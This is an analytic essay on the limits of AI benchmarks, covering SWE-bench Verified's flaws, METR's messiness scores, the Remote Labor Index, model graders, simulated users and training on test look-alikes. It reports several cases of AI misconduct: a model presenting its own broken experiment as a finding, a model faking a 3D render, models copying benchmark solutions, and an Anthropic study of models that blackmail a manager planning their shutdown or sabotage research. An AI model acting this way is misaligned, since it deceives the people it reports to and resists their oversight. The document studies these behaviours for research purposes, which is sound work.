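Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the combined Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable scores 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They differ by 17 points on work tasks, but that gap comes from a small sample. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks, as in October, has a standard error of 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but its true size could be anywhere from a couple of points to about 30.

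The October round supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but they did equally well at Epoch's work. The index was still informative about larger differences, since the lower-ranked open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, though it was much less useful for choosing between the two leaders.

Some failures clearly had nothing to do with missing information. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, even though its own results contained everything it needed to spot the mistake. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These problems also look like weak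 judgement.

The graphic design tasks are harder to interpret. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still crammed too much into a chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. A better designer might have inferred the style from the examples. But the Epoch designer also had experience working there, and nobody gave the same examples to a skilled designer from outside. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the gap came from skill and how much from familiarity with Epoch.

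Epoch's graders know what their organisation needs, so they can tell whether work is usable there. Because the grading depends on that knowledge, an outside team would find it hard to repeat, and another employer might mind different faults. The models also had nobody to ask for clarification. A new employee who was unsure what a chart was for would ask a colleague, but this test gives no credit for asking.

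### Messiness

METR, a research organisation that evaluates leading models, has tried to measure directly how much test tasks differ from real ones. Its best-known statistic is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR worried that their tasks, mostly in software, were tidier than real work, so they rated the longer ones on 16 yes-or-no properties and added up the answers to get a "messiness" score.

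Several of the 16 properties match the subjects of the earlier sections. A task gets a point if the situation is novel, if the solver has to look for information, or if the instructions don't specify how the result will be scored. Other properties concern mistakes that can't be undone, limited resources, and surroundings that change while the solver works.

The tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For each additional messiness property, models did about eight percentage points worse than task length alone would predict. But they had improved over time at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks.

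That last finding is the best argument for trusting benchmark trends, because it suggests that real performance may be rising as fast as scores, even if the scores overstate what models can do at work. But even the messier half of the tasks was tidy compared with ordinary office work, and the eight-point penalty per property can't simply be extrapolated to messier tasks. Going from 3 properties to 12 would lower the success rate by 72 points, which is impossible for any task that starts below 72%. The messiness score also gives every property the same weight, so a task with unclear instructions and a task with a strict budget can both score 1, even if one is harder for a model than the other.

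The same paper reports a rare experiment on how familiarity with a codebase affects the time a task takes. METR paid experienced outside contractors to resolve a handful of issues from its own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the METR staff who maintained the code, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The contractors could already program, so they must have spent most of the extra time learning how this particular code worked. A model that fails a job that takes an insider 20 minutes may therefore be failing one that would take a capable outsider several hours. The sample was very small, and all the issues came from one organisation.

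### Code that passes its tests but that nobody would use

SWE-bench requires only that a change pass the tests. Software maintainers also expect tidy code, documentation and new tests, and they often have conventions that aren't in the request.

*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (METR, 2025) compared automated test results with human review of the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the maintainers had written, but METR's reviewers read the code and judged none of it fit to merge (add to the project) as it stood. The attempts that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken to do the whole task.

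Eighteen tasks and one early-2025 model are limited evidence. METR followed up in March 2026 with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project). Four maintainers of three projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have turned down roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers' judgments also vary from person to person and over time. When shown human-written changes that the projects had accepted, the reviewers turned down about a third. The estimate of one half already allows for this inconsistency.

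Some of the maintainers' complaints point to a lack of skill, such as when code breaks another part of the program. Others, such as complaints about style, may only mean that the agent didn't know a convention, although it could often have learned it by reading the surrounding files. The agents also submitted their work once, without feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after review. The study shows that test results overstate how much code is ready to use, but it doesn't show how much would become ready after one round of comments. Newer models released since then may well produce a higher share of usable code.

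### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, such as architectural drawings, product models, animations, audio and web applications. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Human judges compare the professional's work with an AI agent's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

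The best agent had a rate of 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three models from 2026, along with the verdicts of an automated judge that the center had tried as a cheaper replacement for human judges.

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
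| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | – |

Fable 5's score is equivalent to 38 projects out of 240, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 20%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are only five projects apart, too few to say which is better.

Part of the rise from 2.5% comes from the stronger harness that the center gave the newer models. They could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. None of the earlier models in the comparison has a published score with this harness, so the data don't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harness.

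An automated judge that is accurate for one generation of models can be badly wrong for the next. The center set its judge's threshold to match human verdicts on four earlier models. On the two newer ones, the judge accepted two to three times as many projects as people did, although it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One GPT-5.5 project shows why. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, which today's agents do poorly. Hong found a related problem at Epoch, where models preferred their own output to better human work.

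In the index's freelance projects, models' success didn't fall as the human working time rose, whereas METR's time horizon depends on long tasks being harder for models than short ones. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of work.

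This range of professions makes the index the broadest test of whether skill in code and text carries over to other work, though developers may have trained their models on some of these professions.

Benchmarks based on real work provide less evidence about how models handle incomplete instructions. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, and concluded that their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. For an animated advertisement, for example, the only input file was the voice-over. This left many choices open, but any professional-looking result would have satisfied the brief. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but not to imply that a model could do a whole job.

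In most of the center's examples, the agent had what it needed and did the work badly. Fable 5 had a reference photo and a table of measurements for a ring but still gave it clumsy prongs. In the original 2025 results, the judges' most common complaints were work below professional standard (45.6% of failures) and missing or incomplete parts (35.7%). We can't tell from either category whether asking the client one question would have helped. GDPval's shortened prompts, described earlier, at least vary the context on purpose.

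### When the context is there but scattered

At work, a missing fact is often in somebody's email, and AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, makes models look for such facts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, its 91 tasks come from simulated multi-week projects with thousands of source files, such as chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports.

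Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks, or about three tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. The necessary context is available in this benchmark, so failures can't be blamed on a user who left something out. A model may fail because it searched poorly, made poor use of what it found or made ordinary mistakes, and the overall score doesn't separate these causes. The Decoder reports that weaker models fail at basic execution and that the kinds of error change as models improve. Running the same tasks with the relevant files in the prompt would show how much of the difficulty lies in the search.

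### What usage logs record

Researchers chose the tasks in every study above. Logs from a commercial product instead record what people ask for and whether the agent or the user stops the work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. But experienced users also let Claude work without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a rising interruption rate does not show that the agent is getting worse.

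Claude also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for both kinds of stop. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
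| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a quarter of Claude's stops (13% plus 12%) were for something the user had left out. This is good evidence that incomplete requests are a normal part of real use and that agents need to be able to ask about them. The largest category on the users' side, "Missing technical context or corrections", is less helpful because it doesn't separate missing context from a lack of skill. It includes both users who add a fact Claude couldn't have known and users who point out a plain mistake.

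The logs also don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. They record an interruption when a person has to step in, but no sign of an error when Claude guesses wrong and the user doesn't notice. Tests like AM-BENCH and UnderSpecBench can count these silent errors because the test designers know what the user intended. But they can't show how common incomplete requests are in real use, because the designers chose how many to include.

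Waiting for answers also takes time. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, summarises a study that Anthropic published in October about its own staff. Claude spent 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. This includes time when the person was reading the results or doing something else, so the figure doesn't isolate the delay caused by clarifying questions. But it does mean an agent that stops at step 3 may wait an hour for a reply. In the simulated conversations of the earlier experiments, the user replied at once, so questions added almost no delay.

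Anthropic's employees and Claude Code's customers are mostly technical people who are used to working with agents, and they choose what to delegate. That choice can distort any success rate taken from logs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds at 90% of clear tasks and 30% of vague ones, and that a user delegates 60 clear tasks and no vague ones. The logged success rate is 90%. A new version succeeds at 95% of clear tasks and 60% of vague ones, so the user also delegates 20 vague tasks. The agent now completes 57 + 12 = 69 of 80 tasks, and its success rate drops to 86% even though it has improved at both kinds of work. To separate changes in the agent's ability from changes in what users delegate, a researcher would have to assign tasks to the agent at random, including ones that users would have kept for themselves.

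## Why hard-to-measure abilities are left out

Many bug reports are vague, including hundreds in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023. Companies mostly reported scores on a later version, SWE-bench Verified, from which OpenAI had removed the vague reports. OpenAI's records of that work show how a reasonable effort to make a test fair can also narrow what it measures.

### The tasks that SWE-bench Verified removed

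Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue (a bug report or request) that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue's text and the project's code, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees, including those the developers wrote for their own fix and older ones that check that nothing else has broken.

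In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they have missed something. A developer could make the setting work, explain in the documentation that it does nothing, or retire it. The developers retired it, and the test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they agreed on in a later discussion, so a model that can't see that discussion would have to guess the wording.

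OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task on whether the issue was "underspecified and hence unfair to be testing on" and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A severe rating from any one of them removed the task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and a few other problems eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for the new benchmark.

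These percentages imply that the two problems usually occurred together. They add up to 99.4%, but the developers removed only 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31.1% of tasks must have had both problems, which is at least four-fifths of the vague ones. A vague issue is much less of a problem if the tests accept any sensible reading, but the tests for most of these vague issues did not.

The new benchmark was fairer. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

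Removing tasks made the set less realistic. Epoch AI calls the remaining tasks a somewhat biased subset of real coding, with clearly written issues and unambiguous solutions, and notes that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. The strict removal rule also eliminated some good tasks. If three developers each independently flagged 10% of the good tasks by mistake, 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of them would be removed. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the tasks that remained.

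The original benchmark didn't give models credit for noticing a vague request either, but its vague tasks were well suited to a test that did. OpenAI published the developers' ratings, so another team could still use them to build such a test.

### Why OpenAI stopped relying on it

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, one set of tests loads a function named "get_annotation", but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

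Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The leading models were already close to that score.

Some models already knew parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the issue doesn't explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning mentioned roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. Such contamination distorts results most on vague tasks, because a model that remembers the answer can pass where skill alone would not be enough.

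OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose makers tried to clarify vague issues by adding a list of requirements to each task. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these lists often dictate details that the tests don't check.

Later in 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a review with AI agents found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks, so the broken tasks they passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those tasks had tests loose enough for an incomplete fix to pass, and models may have passed others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent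 of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI says some tasks are vague because developers wrote the issues for one another and often settled the details in long discussions. If a benchmark leaves out those discussions, its makers have to discard the vague issues, add all the missing details, or accept unfair tasks.

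### Programs need an outcome that someone can specify in advance

A program can grade an answer only if the programmer knows beforehand what a correct result looks like, so some tasks are much easier to include than others. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a test of office tasks by the company Kamiwaza AI. The first version sensibly starts with files, text searches, spreadsheets and simple databases, partly because such tasks are "easier to validate". Specialized business systems were left for later because they need more expertise and infrastructure.

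Even in a domain with clear records, a fixed rule can miss much of what matters. τ-bench grades a customer-service agent by comparing the final database with the expected one. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues had people play the customers, they rated 70.6% of the failed conversations as successful and 33% of the passed ones as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can be wrong, for instance if they don't notice that the agent booked the wrong flight, but the database check doesn't measure whether an agent explained a refusal well or left the customer confused.

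### Experts are expensive and often disagree

Human experts can grade work that no program can check. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt 220 tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a professional's work, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which costs $86 at median wages. At that rate, grading one model would cost about $170,000. Later comparisons of the same task were probably quicker, but the average across all comparisons was still more than an hour, so the total would be at least $90,000.

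In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Vague tasks would probably lower agreement further, since two experts might have different ideas of what the client wanted. The researchers had reviewers confirm that another professional could do each task with the context provided. They also excluded tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge or on communication between people. Despite an average of five reviews per task, experts rated 8.4% of the full set as underspecified.

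### Language models as graders

A language model can grade free text much more cheaply, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, concludes that writing a rubric for each task improves agreement between automatic and human grades more than anything else does. It argues that agreement isn't enough in law, where a grader should also apply a stated standard and justify the result. A rubric makes this possible because a reader can see which criteria an answer failed.

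Two other studies tested model graders on work without a single right answer. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) uses conversations that test conflict resolution and project management, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses business cases with automatically written rubrics. The table compares them with GDPval.

| Material | Measure of agreement | Between people | Between model and people |
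|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval) | Share of judgements that agree | 71% | 66% |
| Conflict resolution and project management | Agreement beyond chance, from 0 to 1 | 0.45–0.64 | Similar |
| Business cases | Rank correlation of scores | Similar | 0.54 |

The three measures aren't comparable with one another, but in each case the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves. That is a modest achievement when people agree so little. If their disagreements are random, averaging several graders helps. When any two graders' scores correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k graders is

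k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

With r = 0.54, the combined scores of three graders have a reliability of 0.78, and those of five have 0.85. The formula doesn't apply to errors that all the graders share, and running the same model five times repeats its bias. Scores from the GDPval grader, which is based on GPT-5, matched experts' judgments less closely on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models rate their own output more favorably.

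Good agreement between a grader and people can also disappear when models improve, as happened with the Remote Labor Index's automated judge. Benchmark makers therefore need to keep checking their grader against people, but many don't report doing so even once. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

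Model graders with good rubrics seem accurate enough to detect large differences between models on open-ended work, but none of these studies tested them on clarification requests. Checking whether an agent asked which of two meetings to move may well be easier than grading a legal essay, because the criterion is narrower.

### Simulated users add errors of their own

A test of whether an agent makes good use of answers needs someone to provide them. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They ran the same agent (GPT-5.5) on 375 customer-service tasks with seven different language models playing the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, a spread larger than many differences between competing models.

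The simulated customers had instructions to wait until the agent asked for a piece of information, but they often volunteered it. One customer began by giving a name and phone number unprompted. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer broke at least one instruction, and volunteering information was the most common fault overall. Volunteering information hardly changed the agent's success rate, but the agent asked fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call in the conversations where it succeeded. A benchmark meant to test whether agents gather missing information can therefore fail to test this without any visible change in the scores.

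Jain and Sandhu's count of broken instructions depends on Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the criteria and applied them. But comparisons with real people also show a problem. In the experiment by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

The error depends on the task and the user, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users make agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Better prompts may not help much. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some features improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9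 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

### New tasks don't stay new

A test of transfer or novel constraints needs tasks that developers haven't trained their models on, and publishing a task makes such training more likely. The issues and fixes in SWE-bench Verified were already public before the benchmark was released. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash little more than the identification number of one task, the model could recite parts of the task and its solution.

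One solution is to generate new versions automatically. Roig's benchmark fills each of its 19 templates with random values 30 times, so a model can't rely on memorized answers. But the kinds of task stay the same, so developers can still train on similar tasks. Designing new kinds of task, as the ARC-AGI-3 team did with its games, takes far more work and has to be repeated when developers catch up.

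Test makers can also keep their tasks private, which makes the tasks harder for outsiders to check. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) discuss FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems by Epoch AI. OpenAI funded the benchmark, and the two organizations kept their partnership secret until OpenAI used the benchmark to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and outsiders could not tell from the score whether OpenAI had kept it.

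Secrecy can hide ordinary mistakes too. If a private test rejects good answers, only its makers can discover this, whereas critics of SWE-Bench Pro could inspect its public tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish each model's response and score on every item, since no one can tell from an overall score which items are faulty. But releasing the items would end their novelty. GDPval's makers compromised by publishing 220 of its 1,320 tasks. Outsiders can check those, but have to trust that the other 1,100 are of similar quality.

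### What fifty tasks can show

Expensive grading and hand-made tasks lead to small benchmarks, and small benchmarks give noisy scores. If a model has a success rate p on n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 50%, this gives:

| Number of tasks | Margin of error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | 36.1% to 63.9% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 46.9% to 53.1% |

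When two models score near 50% and each attempts 50 tasks, their scores must differ by about 20 points to show that one is better. With 1,000 tasks each, a gap of about 4.4 points is enough. The gap can be smaller if both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones. Expert review at $86 per task would cost $4,300 for 50 tasks and $86,000 for 1,000, so detecting a gap about 4.5 times smaller would cost 20 times as much.

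τ-bench's airline section has exactly 50 tasks. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, the same agent scored between 64% and 92% on it depending on who played the customer. That gap is probably too large to be chance alone, but comparing the highest and lowest of seven noisy results exaggerates it. Large benchmarks can have the same problem in the parts that matter most. Only 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a developer more than an hour, so a score of 50% on those has a margin of almost 15 points.

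Repeating the same tasks reduces the variation between runs but doesn't add new kinds of task. Roig's benchmark normally grades 4,560 attempts per model, all from 19 templates. That gives a precise average for those 19 templates, but the effective sample size for office work in general is closer to 19 than to 4,560.

### Rankings reward a single number

Branford and Kraft argue that leaderboards also shape what researchers build. The top model's makers gain prestige, citations, downloads and public trust, so developers compete on benchmarks that produce a clear winner. As a more extreme case, they cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the company had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results.

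A test of clarification requests is hard to reduce to a single number because it has to measure at least two things: how often a model asks when it should, and how often it asks when it needn't. To combine them, the test's makers have to decide how bad an unnecessary question is compared with a wrong guess. A busy executive and an administrator of a live database would choose different weights, and the choice could change which model scores highest.

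The evidence that these incentives keep vague tasks out of benchmarks is indirect. Branford and Kraft argue from social theory and a few well-known cases, and don't study how test makers choose tasks. OpenAI and Roig gave fairness and ease of validation as the reasons for their own choices.

### Are vague tasks worth including?

The best argument for removing vague tasks is that they may measure luck. Suppose an issue has three equally plausible readings and the tests accept only one. A perfect programmer with nobody to ask would pass a third of the time, while a much weaker model that had memorized the fix would always pass. Adding more such tasks would make the score more precise, but it wouldn't make it a better measure of ability.

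This is a strong objection to the tasks that OpenAI removed, but it depends on how the benchmark grades them. A benchmark can instead keep a complete version of every task for comparison, as AM-BENCH does. GDPval did this on a small scale with shortened prompts, which averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 scored lower on the short prompts than on the complete ones, which was evidence about the effect of missing context and not just a lack of professional skill. The comparison still doesn't show whether a wrong guess was unreasonable.

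A grader can also accept several outcomes. For the task with the unmentioned function name, it could run the finished program and check whether the output is right, whatever the function is called. Human experts can likewise accept different outcomes when they compare two finished pieces of work. But a grader that is too lenient will pass bad work. In SWE-Bench Pro, the human reviewers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

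If the readings of a task differ too much for one grader to accept them all, the benchmark can grade the model's clarifying question instead. In the scikit-learn example, a model could get credit for asking whether the "copy" setting should work or be retired. The test could end there, with a rubric to judge the question. The benchmark would need a simulated user only if it also tested what the model does with the answer, and it would then have to check that the simulated user doesn't reveal the answer too early. Either version also needs some clear tasks, so that a model can't score well by asking every time.

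## How benchmarks shape the training of models

Developers use benchmarks to decide what to train as well as to measure the result, so models may get less training in abilities that the suites leave out.

### From a test to a training set

A developer that wants a higher score on tasks like AM-BENCH's line count can write a program that generates thousands of text files, some with a final newline and some without, along with the right count for each. The model attempts each task several times, and another program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This score is a verifiable reward, a training signal that comes from an automatic test of correctness. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that earned a 1 more likely.

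Many training methods compare a model's attempts at the same task. For example, a model might attempt a vaguely worded task eight times. It guesses the intended meaning twice and earns 1 each time, guesses wrong five times and earns 0, and once asks the user what they meant. Asking also earns 0, because the checker rewards only the right result. The average reward is 0.25, so the two lucky guesses are 0.75 above average and the other six attempts are 0.25 below. Training therefore discourages asking as much as guessing wrong. A developer can avoid this by using only fully specified tasks, but then the model gets no practice in asking.

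Training tasks and their checkers cost money to build. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that investment will go first to fields where developers can assemble the necessary data and expect a profit.

Careful developers check their training tasks against the benchmarks they report. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items, including items from three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that matched in meaning. Such a check can catch copied test items, but a new command-line task can pass it and still train the model on the same kind of work that Terminal-Bench tests.

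*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls this second problem biased overtraining, to distinguish it from the leaking of test items. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM suite, counts both as contamination, even if the developer chose the training data for good reasons. By that definition, our line-counting model would be contaminated for a line-counting benchmark although it had never seen a test item.

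A developer can reasonably train a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark. Training it to repair software, for example, teaches it a useful skill and should raise its SWE-bench score. The score becomes misleading when people take it as evidence of a wider skill that the training didn't improve.

### Gains that stay close to the test

Gains from training on benchmarks can be narrow. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained small, older models on nine of the ten tests in a short version of HELM, then tested them on all ten. The T5 models, for example, scored high on the nine tests they were trained on and much lower on the tenth. This is an extreme case, because the models were trained on the tests themselves and are tiny by today's standards.

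The best-known sign that leading commercial models have practised for a benchmark comes from the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, while people see each digit as a colour. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". Both colours were right, although the prompt didn't give the colour code or mention ARC. Even after inferring that the digits stood for colours, a model that matched the ten colours to the ten digits at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

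Gemini had therefore almost certainly seen ARC material in training, but it's much less clear that Google deliberately trained it on look-alike puzzles. Hundreds of puzzles and many open-source programs for solving them are public, so a large collection of web text could easily include the colour code. ARC Prize said it could not tell whether the training was intentional or how much it had helped. It described how a developer could train on look-alike puzzles using the loop from the first section, in which a model generates puzzles and trains on them. The colour code is consistent with such a loop but doesn't show that Google used one.

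Some competitors have openly trained on generated puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's contest used such puzzles heavily. It also notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores with their models in 2025, which gave each company a reason to want higher scores.

### Anthropic's experiment with look-alike training

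Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) work at Anthropic, so in *Teaching Claude Why* they could vary the training data themselves. Their test measures behaviour rather than skill, by putting a model in a fictional job where it can achieve its goal unethically. In one scenario, a manager plans to shut the model down, and the model finds emails about his affair that it could use for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

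The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved in these scenarios.

| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model also reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
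| The same kind of data, in a larger amount | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it, which is quite different from the test. Yet this data worked as well as 28 times as much data that resembled the test.

The two models looked equally good on the original test, but not in the separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on look-alikes did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues therefore regard training on look-alikes as risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

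The quality of the explanations in the training data evidently mattered a great deal, whatever the subject, so the advice data didn't succeed merely by being different. Claude drafted each answer in that data and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Adding better reasoning to the look-alike data had a similarly large effect, cutting the rate from 15% to about 3%.

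Earlier training can also affect how broadly a model generalizes from what it learns. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, though this material was not specifically about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same further training. The two models generalized to different values.

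Because the copies of Sonnet 4 started out the same, the experiment is strong evidence that the training data caused the differences. But the same company ran the experiment and wrote the audits, and the result may not apply to skills such as programming. Anthropic also used look-alike scenarios to train two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

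### Reasoning practice that helps elsewhere

Some training does improve skills on quite different tasks. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained two small open models on symbolic puzzles that require no knowledge of the world. They used a different puzzle for each of three kinds of reasoning:

- For deduction, the model finds values that make a formula true. If "A or B" is true and A is false, then B must be true.
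- For induction, it works out the pattern in a series of numbers and gives the next one.
- For abduction, it reasons backwards from a conclusion to the facts that could explain it.

The small models learned from about 142,000 worked solutions supplied by two larger models. The researchers then tested the small models on five sets of questions in ordinary language, such as detective stories and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Scores rose by up to 14.6 points on these questions and up to 56 points on the symbolic puzzles, so much of the improvement was limited to tasks like those in the training.

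Training in deduction transferred best. Even on the detective stories, which call for abduction, Qwen3-8B scored 44.5% after training in deduction and 38.6% after training in abduction. The kinds of training differed much less when averaged over all five sets, with Qwen3-8B's best averages ranging from 69.0% to 70.1%.

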